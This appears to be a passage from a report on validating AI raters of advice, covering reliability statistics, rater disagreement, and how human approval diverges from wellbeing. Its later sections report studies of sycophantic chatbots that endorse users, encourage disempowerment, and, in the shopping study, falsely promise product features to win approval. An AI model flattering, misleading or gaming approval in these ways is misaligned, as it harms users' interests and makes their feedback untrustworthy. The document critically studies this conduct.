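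The Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20) measures how consistently the lines of a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 on Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct verdicts, so a rater that never erred would have scored almost the same. The match was partly a coincidence. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to 0.47, but the model's errors clustered in particular answers and questions, which raised it again. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how widely the answers varied in quality.

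Entering such a figure in Spearman's formula gives a meaningless result. The model's total scores correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals. Someone who took 0.52 as the model's reliability and corrected for it would get 0.92 / √0.52, or about 1.28, but a correlation cannot exceed 1.

The other two statistics are easy to mistake for the accuracy of the model's pass-or-fail decisions, which was 92.8% with a pass mark of five claims out of ten. The dependability index, which compares squared distances from the pass mark, was 0.60 for the model and would have been 0.54 for a rater without errors. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.81 for the model and would have been 0.78 for a rater without errors. It estimates whether an answer's result reflects how the answer would do on a wider range of claims, so it counts the choice of claims as a source of error even when every verdict is correct.

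Zhu explains that one model with one prompt gives no variation that belongs to the rater alone. The model's errors mix with real differences between the answers and between the checklist lines, and no calculation on the same verdicts can separate them. Separating them requires either correct labels or several wordings of the prompt. Running one prompt repeatedly only measures randomness in the model's output. Zhu used a single model and artificial answers, but this argument applies to any model.

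The advice rater's developers have no correct labels, but they could reword its prompt and measure how much the scores change. That would give them a reasonable estimate of rel_M.

### Certifying accuracy against an unseen truth

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) try to show from agreement alone that a model is more accurate than the average annotator, even when the correct labels are unknown. They calculate an upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower limit on the model's, and certify the model as superhuman if its lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit.

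The upper limit is the square root of the average agreement over all pairs of annotators, counting each annotator's agreement with themselves as 1. It assumes that annotators are positively correlated, so that each one is at least as likely to be right when another is right as they are in general:

P(*i* is right | *j* is right) ≥ P(*i* is right)

Two people who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Under the assumption, they are both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. Their agreement rate is therefore at least this product. Averaging over all pairs and taking the square root gives the limit.

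The lower limit is the model's agreement with the panel's combined label, such as the majority vote. It assumes that where the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct label as any particular wrong one:

P(model is right | panel is wrong) ≥ P(model gives wrong label *x* | panel is wrong), for every *x*

For yes-or-no items, this means the model is right on at least half of the items the panel gets wrong. With three or more labels, the proof needs the stronger condition that the model is right on those items at least as often as it repeats the panel's wrong label.

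When its assumptions hold, the method is conservative and can fail to certify a machine that is more accurate than any of the human raters. If five people are each right on 80% of items and err independently, the upper limit is 86%. Their majority is right on 94% of items, so a perfect machine agrees with it on 94% and is certified. A machine that is right on 90% of items, with independent errors, agrees with the majority on only 85% and is not certified.

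Shared errors can violate the second assumption. Suppose five people judge whether 100 replies will help the person who receives them. All five judge 70 of the replies correctly. The other 30 are warm but harmful, and each person independently recognizes the harm one time in five. An AI rater also judges the 70 correctly but never recognizes the harm in the other 30. The people are right 76% of the time and the AI rater 70%. Yet the upper limit for people is 96%, while the AI rater agrees with their majority on about 98% of replies. The method would therefore classify the AI rater as superhuman even though it is less accurate than the people.

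Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers, in which ten people and a model picked the most common colour or shape in each of 100 images. Both assumptions held, as did a stricter form of the second that covers the stronger condition. The researchers then applied the method to language tasks without known answers. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model SemBERT agreed with the majority label on 91.9% of items, above the upper limit of 90.4%. On a test of positive and negative sentiment, StructBERT reached 97.1%, above the limit of 96.0%.

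Using a less strict version of the upper limit, Xu and colleagues put their confidence at 99.99% for SemBERT and at most 62% for StructBERT, whose test set was much smaller. These percentages account for sampling error but not for the chance that the assumptions are false. They recommend collecting a few correct labels to check those assumptions, which for the advice rater would mean waiting for some of the outcomes.

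### Shared bias counts as reliability

Warm but harmful replies cause the same problem for Spearman's formula. In the terms of Section 1, the reliability of human ratings is the share of their variance that comes from *T* + *B*, the true value plus the shared bias. If every rater overrates the same warm replies, their shared error counts as signal.

Suppose *T* and *B* are unrelated and each account for a quarter of the variance in one person's ratings, while personal bias and noise account for the rest. Human reliability is then 0.5. The table compares two AI raters with no noise.

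| What the AI rater tracks | Observed correlation with one person | Corrected correlation | Correlation with the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value plus shared bias | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| True value only | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

An AI rater with a corrected correlation of 1 matches what people have in common, including their errors. The rater that is right about every reply gets 0.71, and without correction it seems no better than another person. With a panel of thousands, the observed correlations would rise to almost 1.00 for the rater that shares people's errors and almost 0.71 for the one that is always right, so the less accurate rater would still score higher. Latent-class models, which estimate hidden correct labels from patterns of agreement, also need assumptions about shared errors.

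Agreement between people is therefore a poor guide to the quality of their labels, although *Beyond Agreement* (2025) quotes a source saying that the data-labelling industry generally believes the opposite. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) shows that agreement can mislead even when annotators share no bias. It assumes that annotators always agree on easy items and label hard ones by coin flip (hard items may include those with more than one defensible answer). If two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items split evenly between two labels, kappa is 0.8, but up to 125 of the 900 agreements could be due to chance, at 95% confidence. If five annotators are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items, kappa may be only about 0.64, yet at most 5% of the unanimous labels are likely to be due to chance, because five coin flips seldom all match.

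Beigman Klebanov and Beigman also cite simulations in which the kind of human error affected how well a classifier seemed to perform. Random labeling errors often made it look worse than it was. When annotators overused one category and the classifier learned to do the same, it often looked better than it was.

*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) found both unreliable labels and shared bias in ratings of classroom teaching. The study compared human experts, GPT models and encoders, which are language models that represent text as numbers for tasks such as scoring. The experts' reliability was very low on some tasks. By standard measures, the encoders did very well on every task, and some results were "super-human". But methods that account for unreliable labels revealed spurious correlations, and racial biases in both the models' and the humans' ratings. Hardy estimated that adding the GPT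 models' ratings to the experts' would make the ratings worse. On some tasks, however, the encoders could cut the cost of human rating by 80% and also reduce bias.

*Measuring Teaching with LLMs* (Hardy, 2025) reported specialised models whose ratings correlated above 0.65 with expert ratings, higher than the average correlation between experts. If the models' errors are independent of the experts' individual errors, the models are closer to the experts' shared judgment than a single expert is. The correlation can't show how much of that shared judgment reflects teaching quality and how much reflects shared bias.

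## Items with more than one defensible rating

Some items have no single right answer (see Section 1), but the calculations in Section 3 treat every difference between people as error around one. If a validation study counts disagreement on these items as noise and keeps only the most popular answer, it penalises an AI rater for giving another defensible one.

### Three sources of disagreement

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister hasn't answered her messages for six months. The chatbot suggests she send one more friendly note and then stop writing, so her sister can get in touch when she is ready. Five people use the advice rater's scale to score how much better off the reply will leave the woman.

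Dan mistakenly gives a piece of advice a 2 because he skimmed it and thought it told a woman to cut her sister off. When he rates it again a week later, he reads it properly and gives it a 7.

Eva and Farid both read carefully but understand the instructions differently. Eva takes "better off" to mean less distressed and gives an 8, because the woman will no longer check her phone every hour. Farid takes it to mean on better terms with her family and gives a 4, because the sisters may drift further apart. The rubric doesn't say which meaning applies. If it did, their scores would probably be closer.

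Grace and Hugo rate a reply with a rubric that counts both peace of mind and family ties. They agree that the woman will feel calmer and that the sisters won't speak all year. Grace gives the reply a 3 because she thinks staying in touch with a sister is worth a great deal of distress, and Hugo gives it an 8 because he doesn't. Rating it again would not change their scores. A stricter rubric could make them agree, but only by settling the question of values in advance for users who may see it differently.

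*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses "rating indeterminacy" for items on which a rater may find several ratings reasonable. The term covers the last two disagreements but not Dan's slip. The documentation of the paper's software lists ambiguity, vagueness and fundamental disagreement as causes. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a workshop paper on the same problem, calls an instruction ambiguous if it gives too little context to infer what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". "Better off" is vague. If the woman had written "I just want this to be over", her message would be ambiguous, since "this" could be the silence or the whole relationship.

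Raters can still disagree when they have better instructions or more expertise. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites one study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement, and another in which the moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed with each other on 29% of removed posts.

High overall agreement can hide this kind of dispute. Gordon and colleagues describe about 24,000 tweets for which the reported agreement between coders was 92%. A majority of coders called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but all of them did so for only 1.3%. So at least one coder disagreed on nearly three quarters of the tweets that a majority called hate speech.

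### How a forced choice loses information

Most rating forms require one answer per item, which is called a forced choice. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking for a response set instead, meaning every rating that the person finds reasonable. Their framework treats a forced-choice rating as the product of three steps:

1. The person has a set of ratings that they would stably accept for the item.
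2. Error may change that set on the day, as when Dan skimmed the reply.
3. The person picks one rating from the set, because the form allows only one.

When raters must pick one label, the researcher can't tell whether they would also have accepted another. Suppose 100 people label a reply "harmful" or "harmless", and 60 choose "harmless". This could happen because 60 people accept only "harmless" and 40 accept only "harmful". It could also happen because 20 accept only "harmless", while 80 accept both labels and split evenly when they have to choose. "Harmful" is a reasonable label to 40% of people in the first case and 80% in the second. Asking more people would only measure the 60–40 split more precisely. Guerdan and colleagues therefore also criticize soft labels, which keep the full split of votes instead of only the winner, because although they are an improvement, they still consist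 of forced choices.

The third step complicates comparisons between people and AI raters because the two may break ties differently. A person who finds both labels reasonable might choose the one more favorable to the chatbot, while a model might choose the more cautious label or whichever option the prompt lists first. Guerdan and colleagues found that models differ from one another in how they resolve such cases, so they can't all resolve them as people do. Forced-choice agreement therefore partly measures whether a model breaks ties the way people do.

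Scoring raters by their agreement with forced-choice labels can favor a rater that makes more clear errors, as in this hypothetical example. People label 100 replies as harmful or harmless. For 40 borderline replies, everyone finds both labels reasonable but chooses "harmless" when forced to pick one. Rater D also calls those 40 replies harmless, but misses half of the clearly harmful ones. Rater E labels every clear case correctly and calls every borderline reply harmful.

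| Replies | Number | Labels people accept | People's forced choice | Rater D | Rater E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful, obvious | 10 | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| Clearly harmful, subtle | 10 | Harmful | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful |
| Borderline | 40 | Both | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful |
| Clearly harmless | 40 | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |

People accept all of Rater E's labels, while ten of Rater D's are plain mistakes of the kind that matters most. A company following the usual procedure would still pick D, because D agrees with people's forced choices on 90% of replies and E on only 60%.

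This doesn't make E's single labels suitable for every purpose. If the company wants to hold back only replies that nobody could reasonably call harmless, it would hold back 40 too many by using E's labels. To avoid this, it can ask the AI rater for response sets as well and decide separately how to treat borderline items. Guerdan and colleagues count an item as harmful if the share of raters who include "harmful" in their response sets exceeds a threshold, τ. A cautious company might set τ at 0.2 and one worried about censorship at 0.8. When raters must choose a single label, the treatment of borderline items depends on how they break ties, without anybody noticing.

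One way to score an AI rater against response sets is to compare the share of people who include each label with the share of the AI rater's runs that include it. If 80% of people include "harmful" for a reply and the AI rater includes it in seven of ten runs, the difference is 0.1, or 0.01 when squared. The mean squared error is the average of these squares over all labels and items.

### What the experiments found

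Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. Their published code draws 200 items per task and has each model rate every item ten times. For each measure of agreement, they checked which model it would select and how well that model performed. Models selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In one example, the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth by the standard method. Such reversals were common across tasks. Selecting by mean squared error on response sets led to much better models than selecting by the forced-choice measures.

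The 31% is the worst case, so the typical loss is smaller. The comparison also assumes that response sets are the right target, since the framework uses them to define which items count as positive. Someone who wants to predict which label people will pick when allowed only one, as in a vote, has no reason to switch.

Raters might also tick every option, which would make the ratings useless. Guerdan and colleagues answer that forcing a choice only hides the uncertainty, and they are right that a company can learn something from a reply with both boxes ticked. But if careful raters tick both boxes for nearly every reply, the question is probably too vague to be worth asking people or models.

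Collecting response sets need not take much more work. According to Guerdan and colleagues, about 100 items with both kinds of rating are enough to estimate response sets reasonably well for a collection that has only forced choices. Yes-or-no questions may even become quicker to answer, because raters don't have to break ties, though long scales probably take more time. Guerdan and colleagues also report that hasty response sets can still be used to rank AI raters reliably, since human error affects the reference labels for every model alike. This is less reassuring if some models share the human errors and others don't, as with the warm but harmful replies in Section 3.

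### Asking people twice

Response sets collected only once don't show which answers were slips. Gordon and colleagues' disagreement deconvolution separates people's stable opinions from this noise by estimating each person's primary label, the one they would give most often if they rated the same item many times.

Many collections of crowdsourced ratings already repeat some questions to check that workers are paying attention. Gordon and colleagues use these repeats to estimate how often a person's label differs from their primary label. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each answer a person gives has the same independent chance, *p*, of being a slip. Two answers from the same person then differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so if people change their answers to 18% of repeated questions, *p* is 0.1.

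The next step removes the slips from the totals. If *s* is the share of people whose primary label is "harmful", the share of "harmful" labels in the data will be:

*q* = *s*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *s*)*p*

If 30% of the labels say "harmful" and *p* is 0.1, *s* comes to 25%. The other five points were slips. The classifier's decision on the reply then faces every person's primary label, instead of one combined label. Calling this reply harmless would agree with the stable opinion of 75% of people, and no single decision could please more. (For collections without repeated questions, Gordon and colleagues approximate the slip rate from patterns in the table of items and ratings.)

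The correction made a large difference to classifiers of toxic comments. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, had reported models with a ROC AUC of 0.95. This score measures how reliably a model ranks a toxic comment above a non-toxic one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gordon and colleagues calculated that even a classifier that reproduced every combined label perfectly would score only 0.73 against people's individual opinions. The correction changed little on classic tasks such as recognising objects in pictures, as one would expect if people's remaining disagreements there are mostly slips. The limit for toxic comments is real, unlike the supposed ceiling in Section 3, because a single decision can't satisfy people who consistently want different ones.

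Asking people to rate the same item twice reveals only slips. If Farid misunderstands the rubric in the same way both times, his misunderstanding counts as a stable opinion. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

The two methods conflict over raters who can't decide between labels. Someone who finds "harmful" and "harmless" equally reasonable might choose one label today and the other next week. Disagreement deconvolution removes that change as noise, while the response-set method measures the person's acceptance of both labels. A study with enough money could ask raters for their response sets twice on a sample of items and count only changes in the set as errors.

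### Whose judgment to match

Once slips are out of the way, somebody has to decide which of the remaining opinions the AI rater should match.

Matching the majority is sensible when a platform must make one decision for everyone and the panel resembles the people it affects. It leaves the fewest people unhappy with each decision, but groups that hold a minority view on many items are repeatedly overruled. Gordon and colleagues cite research in which feminist activists, antiracism activists and amateur annotators labelled hate speech differently, so the majority's answer also depends on who is on the panel.

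An AI rater could instead predict the spread of views and report, for example, that 25% of people would call a reply harmful. This shows the minority view and suits research, or a system in which a person makes the final decision. An automatic filter must still turn that percentage into a decision. Gordon and colleagues point out that YouTube must either stop a video from earning money or not, so a model could predict the spread of opinion perfectly and still make decisions that many users reject.

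The remaining option is to name whose judgment counts, such as counsellors or people who have lost contact with a relative. For the advice rater, the best choice on questions of value is the person who asked. Whether a calm year without her sister leaves the woman better off depends on how much she cares about calm and about her sister, and neither Grace nor Hugo can decide that for her. But the advice rater can learn little about her priorities from a single message, so it would often have to guess them or give a different score for each plausible set.

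Developers can't use an agreement statistic to decide which group's ratings should be the benchmark. A kappa of 0.7 with counsellors is evidence for a different claim than a kappa of 0.7 with users, and developers who choose the group after seeing the results can choose whichever one makes their rater look better.

### Telling tolerance from error

Accepting several answers makes it easier to excuse a wrong one. Suppose the chatbot had told the woman that people who stay silent for six months never get back in touch. That is false, but some raters might not know it and consider "accurate" a reasonable label. If enough of them tick it, an AI rater's score won't suffer when it also rates the claim accurate. A developer could also describe any embarrassing disagreement between its AI rater and human raters as a legitimate difference of opinion.

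Asking raters to score an item again and giving them better information can both help expose such errors. If Dan changes his score on a second reading, his first score shouldn't count as defensible. If raters drop the label "accurate" after seeing evidence about estranged families, they had accepted it only because they didn't know enough. Grace and Hugo would keep their scores in both tests. The threshold also helps somewhat, because any sensible setting would exclude a label that only one careless person in twenty accepts.

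These tests work less well on predictions. Two well-informed counsellors might share the same values and still disagree, after every rereading, about whether the sister will write back. Their disagreement would look just like Grace and Hugo's, though one of the counsellors will turn out to be wrong. Developers can reduce the confusion by asking separately what will probably happen and how good that would be for the woman. They can check answers to the first question against what later happens, and keep response sets for the second.

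## When human approval diverges from long-run wellbeing

Many chatbots ask users to rate replies with a thumbs-up button, which measures momentary approval. A user who asks for advice knows her own priorities better than any counsellor does, but her rating also depends partly on a guess about how things will turn out, and the reply she is rating may have caused that guess to be wrong.

### Flattering replies in controlled experiments

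*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some had a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the others had a non-sycophantic one.

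The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic replies, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

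The live chat, the closest of the three to real use, showed smaller effects in the same direction. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their behaviour. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Neither changing the tone of the reply nor telling people that an AI had written it significantly changed how much the reply affected their judgment.

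If a company validated the advice rater against quality ratings like these, the rater would look better the more it favoured replies that left people less willing to reconcile.

Cheng and colleagues measured intentions soon after the conversation, not later wellbeing. Someone who feels less like apologising tonight may still apologise next week. Repair may also be bad for the person, for example if the partner is cruel. The Reddit forum had given a verdict on the imagined conflicts, but in the live chats the chatbot had only the participant's account, and some participants may have been right. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. Part of each difference could come from disapproving replies making people more contrite. Even so, random assignment gives good evidence that the type of reply caused both the higher ratings and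 the lower willingness to repair.

### Approval ratings in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They searched for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on each of these three dimensions as none, mild, moderate or severe.

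Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was rated severe on any given dimension. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential on some dimension, the highest rate of any topic. In typical examples, the chatbot declared a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote a message for the user to send to the partner word for word.

The approval ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On all three dimensions, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than conversations in general.

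Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a potential distortion had actually occurred, such as a user returning to say that they had sent the message and regretted it. For value judgments and actions, approval of these conversations fell well below the baseline, but for false beliefs it stayed above. The drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because the signs of a distorted action often included regret, and people who express regret are likely to give fewer thumbs-up. The result for false beliefs is more informative. Users who had absorbed a conspiracy theory and seemed to have acted on it still approved of the conversation, so time and consequences don't automatically correct a rating.

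The people who click feedback buttons may also differ from other users. Anthropic notes in its summary of the study that the feedback sample probably contains too many very helpful and very bad conversations. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard preference model. Developers train these models to predict which replies people will prefer, then use them as a reward in training. The researchers created 360 artificial conversations likely to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best of an increasing number of replies. If the model favoured disempowerment, the share of disempowering replies among its picks should have risen as it chose from more replies, but the share barely changed. This is less alarming than the thumbs-up data, but the preference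 model still didn't noticeably reduce the problem, although its developers had trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

### Using an AI rater to find fault with human ratings

The claim that users approve of disempowering conversations depends on Claude Opus 4.5 recognising such conversations. To check whether it does, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales (the three dimensions above and four risk factors, such as emotional attachment), giving 350 labels. The model matched 74% of the labels exactly and was within one level of 96%. Agreement within one level is weak evidence of accuracy here, as it was on Au and Noronha's three-point scale, because "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe". There was no second labeller, so the study can't show how well people agree on these scales.

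The check on signs of real disempowerment was much more limited. Sharma and colleagues adjusted the prompts until the model's labels matched their own on a handful of examples, but they found no examples for value judgments. The low approval in that category therefore depends on a classifier that nobody had tested on a genuine case.

This evidence is somewhat circular, because the study uses an AI rater to show that human ratings are misleading, and the reason for trusting the AI rater is that it agrees with a human. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the two human judgments differ. The labeller read a whole transcript with a rubric and had no stake in it, while the user gave a rating about their own life by clicking a button. Someone can consistently trust the labeller more, but agreement between the labeller and the model can't justify that choice of standard.

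A more specific problem is that the rubric takes the user's attitude into account. For value judgments, it treats a conversation as healthier when the user keeps pushing back than when the user accepts the chatbot's verdicts. Satisfied users probably push back less. Suppose 1,000 people receive equally good advice and 700 of them like it. If 10% of the satisfied users and 40% of the dissatisfied ones push back, a rater that flagged every conversation without pushback would flag 630 satisfied users and 180 dissatisfied ones. The flagged conversations would have 78% approval, against 70% overall, although the advice was equally good. The real effect may be much smaller, but the study can't rule it out. Rating only the chatbot's side of the conversation would reduce the problem.

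Cheng and colleagues' experiments largely avoid this circularity because their findings on approval and repair come from participants' own answers after random assignment. The researchers did use an AI rater to estimate that chatbots endorse users' actions 49% more often than people do.

Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the thumbs-up data may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Many people like to let someone they trust decide for them, and they may be right to if they are tired or know little about the subject. Deference counts as disempowerment under the study's definition only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that don't fit the person's values. High approval might then show that users got what they wanted. Asking the same people again after they have seen the consequences would help distinguish a lasting wish to defer from a passing one.

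### Rating with hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried this in a setting where the consequences were quick and clear. A chatbot advised customers on products whose features only it could see, so a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution had to rely on it to find out which ones had it. The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on feedback given straight after the conversation, and another on feedback given after they had simulated the customer's decision and its result. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer in training, so the training feedback was not human.

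Then 200 people used the finished chatbots. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and up to 1 for buying something suitable, with the maximum at the lowest price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
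|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, although customers of the first chatbot would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. An AI rater that predicted immediate ratings perfectly would have missed the difference in how customers fared.

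Approval also seems to become less informative when a chatbot is trained on it. Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback. Even if users' approval of a chatbot correlates with their interests now, a developer can't assume that it still will after training on that approval.

Liang and colleagues explain that someone who rates a reply immediately has to predict its consequences, so the chatbot can raise the rating by making that prediction more optimistic. A simulated outcome instead comes from a separate process that doesn't see the chatbot's claims. If the chatbot falsely promises 8K resolution, the simulated customer buys the television and finds that it lacks this feature. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot can't gain by persuading the customer to believe them.

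The effects of relationship advice are much harder to simulate. In the shopping study, the researchers assigned each customer a requirement and used a table of features to check whether a product met it, but no such table exists for a marriage. A simulation of the year after an ultimatum would depend on assumptions about how partners usually react. If its designers wrongly assumed that ultimatums work, hindsight feedback would train the chatbot to recommend them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough where consequences unfold over many stages.

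### Five possible targets

Developers could compare the advice rater with at least five benchmarks. The table applies each one to the woman from Section 1 whose chatbot urged her to give an ultimatum. Considered judgment means what she would say after reflection or with more information. Hindsight, which is her considered judgment after the consequences, has its own row.

| Target | Question about the reply | What success would mean for the advice rater |
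|---|---|---|
| Momentary approval | Does she like it when she reads it? | It predicts which replies please users |
| Considered judgment | Does she still think it wise after sleeping on it and hearing her partner's side? | It predicts which replies users endorse on reflection |
| Hindsight | Is she glad a year later that she received it? | It predicts which advice users will be glad or sorry to have had |
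| Expert opinion | Does an experienced counsellor expect it to help her? | It can replace a counsellor who reads the same exchange |
| Measured outcomes | Do people who receive such replies do better a year later than similar people who receive different ones? | It predicts effects on wellbeing, as far as the measures capture wellbeing |

A person's rating of the same reply can change over time. A woman might rate an AI's reply about her partner 9 out of 10 on the evening she receives it, then 5 a few days later, when her partner explains that he had lost his job and was ashamed to tell her. A year later, after the couple have separated, she might give it an 8 because she has met someone she likes. Her later ratings reflect facts that neither she nor the AI had on the first evening, but also luck that the reply did not cause.

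Considered judgment is the cheapest improvement on momentary approval, since it takes days instead of a year. It should remove some of the effect of a warm tone, though the woman still has to guess the future. A counsellor has to guess too, but has seen other couples and has less reason to enjoy flattery aimed at somebody else. Against that, the counsellor doesn't know what the woman values, and may share the rest of the profession's mistakes. (Expert reviewers can still settle some disputes between raters, which a later section takes up.)

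Measured outcomes come closest to what the advice rater is supposed to predict. They are slow and expensive to collect, but a wellbeing questionnaire measures how the user's life is going rather than what they thought of the reply. This matters because people can like advice that doesn't help them. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found discernible long-term benefits to wellbeing.

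### What a fully informed person would want

Preferring considered judgment or hindsight to momentary approval assumes that people's better-informed wishes are a better guide to what is good for them. Philosophers have developed this assumption into full-information accounts of wellbeing. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) summarises Peter Railton's version as the view that something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it.

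The last part of the formula matters because the informed self chooses for the actual self, not for itself. A woman who knew everything about her partner would have no use for an honest conversation with him, since she would learn nothing from it. But she could still want her actual, uninformed self to want that conversation.

These accounts explain how people can be wrong about their own good without making anyone else the authority on it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would be doomed. Marrying him would not benefit her, judged by what she herself would want if she knew this. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds it attractive that a person's good should depend on something in herself, because otherwise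 she might have no reason to care about it.

Sobel (1994) had earlier argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, he objects that the limitations removed by full information "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. Hope may be an example. A person's hope that her relationship will last may be part of what makes it good for her, but she could hardly have that hope if she knew exactly how each of her possible relationships would end. Her informed self might then see little point in a relationship she is right to treasure.

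Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examines the common idea that we could evaluate our options if we had enough information about all of them at once. One difficulty is that some of this information is about what it is like to live a particular life. To know what ten years of marriage and ten years alone would each be like, a woman would have to take in two experiences that would each have changed her, perhaps in opposite ways. Someone who could hold both in mind might have a different character from hers, and it isn't clear why that person's wishes should determine what is good for her.

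Shemmer's own objection is that a person's informed self can't reasonably want her to have a desire that would be irrational for her to have. There has to be some rational way for her to acquire the desire, so what the informed self could want for her is limited by what it could reliably convey to her.

Sobel's and Rosati's objections are serious for a definition of wellbeing but less serious for the practice of correcting ratings. We can see that the woman changed her rating when she heard about the lost job without imagining her knowing everything. A developer can supply one relevant fact at a time and check whether the rating changes. The objections do rule out assuming that ratings will always converge on one correct answer as people learn more, because some experiences change what people care about, and the ratings before and after may both be sound.

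### The charge of paternalism

Suppose the company trains its chatbot on the advice rater's scores, and the chatbot then takes the woman's side less warmly. She liked the old replies and never asked anyone to improve her. A critic could say that the company has replaced her judgment of what is good for her with its own.

Sharma and colleagues partly agree with this critic. They hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI which substitutes its own value judgments, however well-intentioned, risks disempowering them. A rater that substitutes its own value judgments can do the same. In one of their artificial conversations, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by the early afternoon asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". Two replies give nearly the same advice, to eat something and then return to work. The grader classed the reply that gave firm orders as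 disempowering and preferred the one that handed the decision back. The preference model scored the firm reply higher, and it may well have been right, because marking that reply down imposes a preference for independence on a user who had asked for a short break from it.

One answer to the critic is that the company can't avoid steering people. Cheng and colleagues' participants hadn't asked to become surer of themselves either, and training a chatbot on thumbs-up clicks would push it towards replies that have this effect. Momentary approval therefore isn't a neutral default, though it doesn't follow that the company has chosen a better target.

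A stronger answer is that the standard can be the user's own. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the ends by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. The shopping study easily meets this condition. The customer wanted 8K resolution, so marking down a false promise of it serves her goal, however pleased she was at the time. The advice rater would also meet it if it marked down a reply for a factual error that the woman would want corrected, but not if it did so because the developers think couples should stay together.

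Her later endorsement is evidence that the standard was hers, but not proof, because advice can change the person who judges it. If a chatbot spends months describing her partner as a narcissist, she may later be glad she left him because she believes the description. This worry is realistic, since some users adopted false beliefs and continued to approve of their conversations. A fairer test would show her the evidence against the description before asking whether she is glad she left.

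The company can also ask people what they want. A chatbot could ask whether the woman wants a decision, another point of view or comfort, and the advice rater could take her answer into account. Medicine works partly like this. Patients depend on doctors' expertise and control of prescriptions, and medical ethics requires doctors both to act in patients' interests and to respect their autonomy.

Some disagreements will remain after all of this. A woman might know her partner's side, understand that an ultimatum could end the relationship, and still prefer a chatbot that backs her. If she would say the same a year later, a low score from the advice rater would be hard to defend as a judgment about her wellbeing. The reply might still be bad for her partner, who has had no say in the conversation. The advice rater scores only whether the person who asked is better off, so a company that wants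 to protect the partner should rate the effect on the partner separately and say so.

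## Whether the rater measures the intended quality

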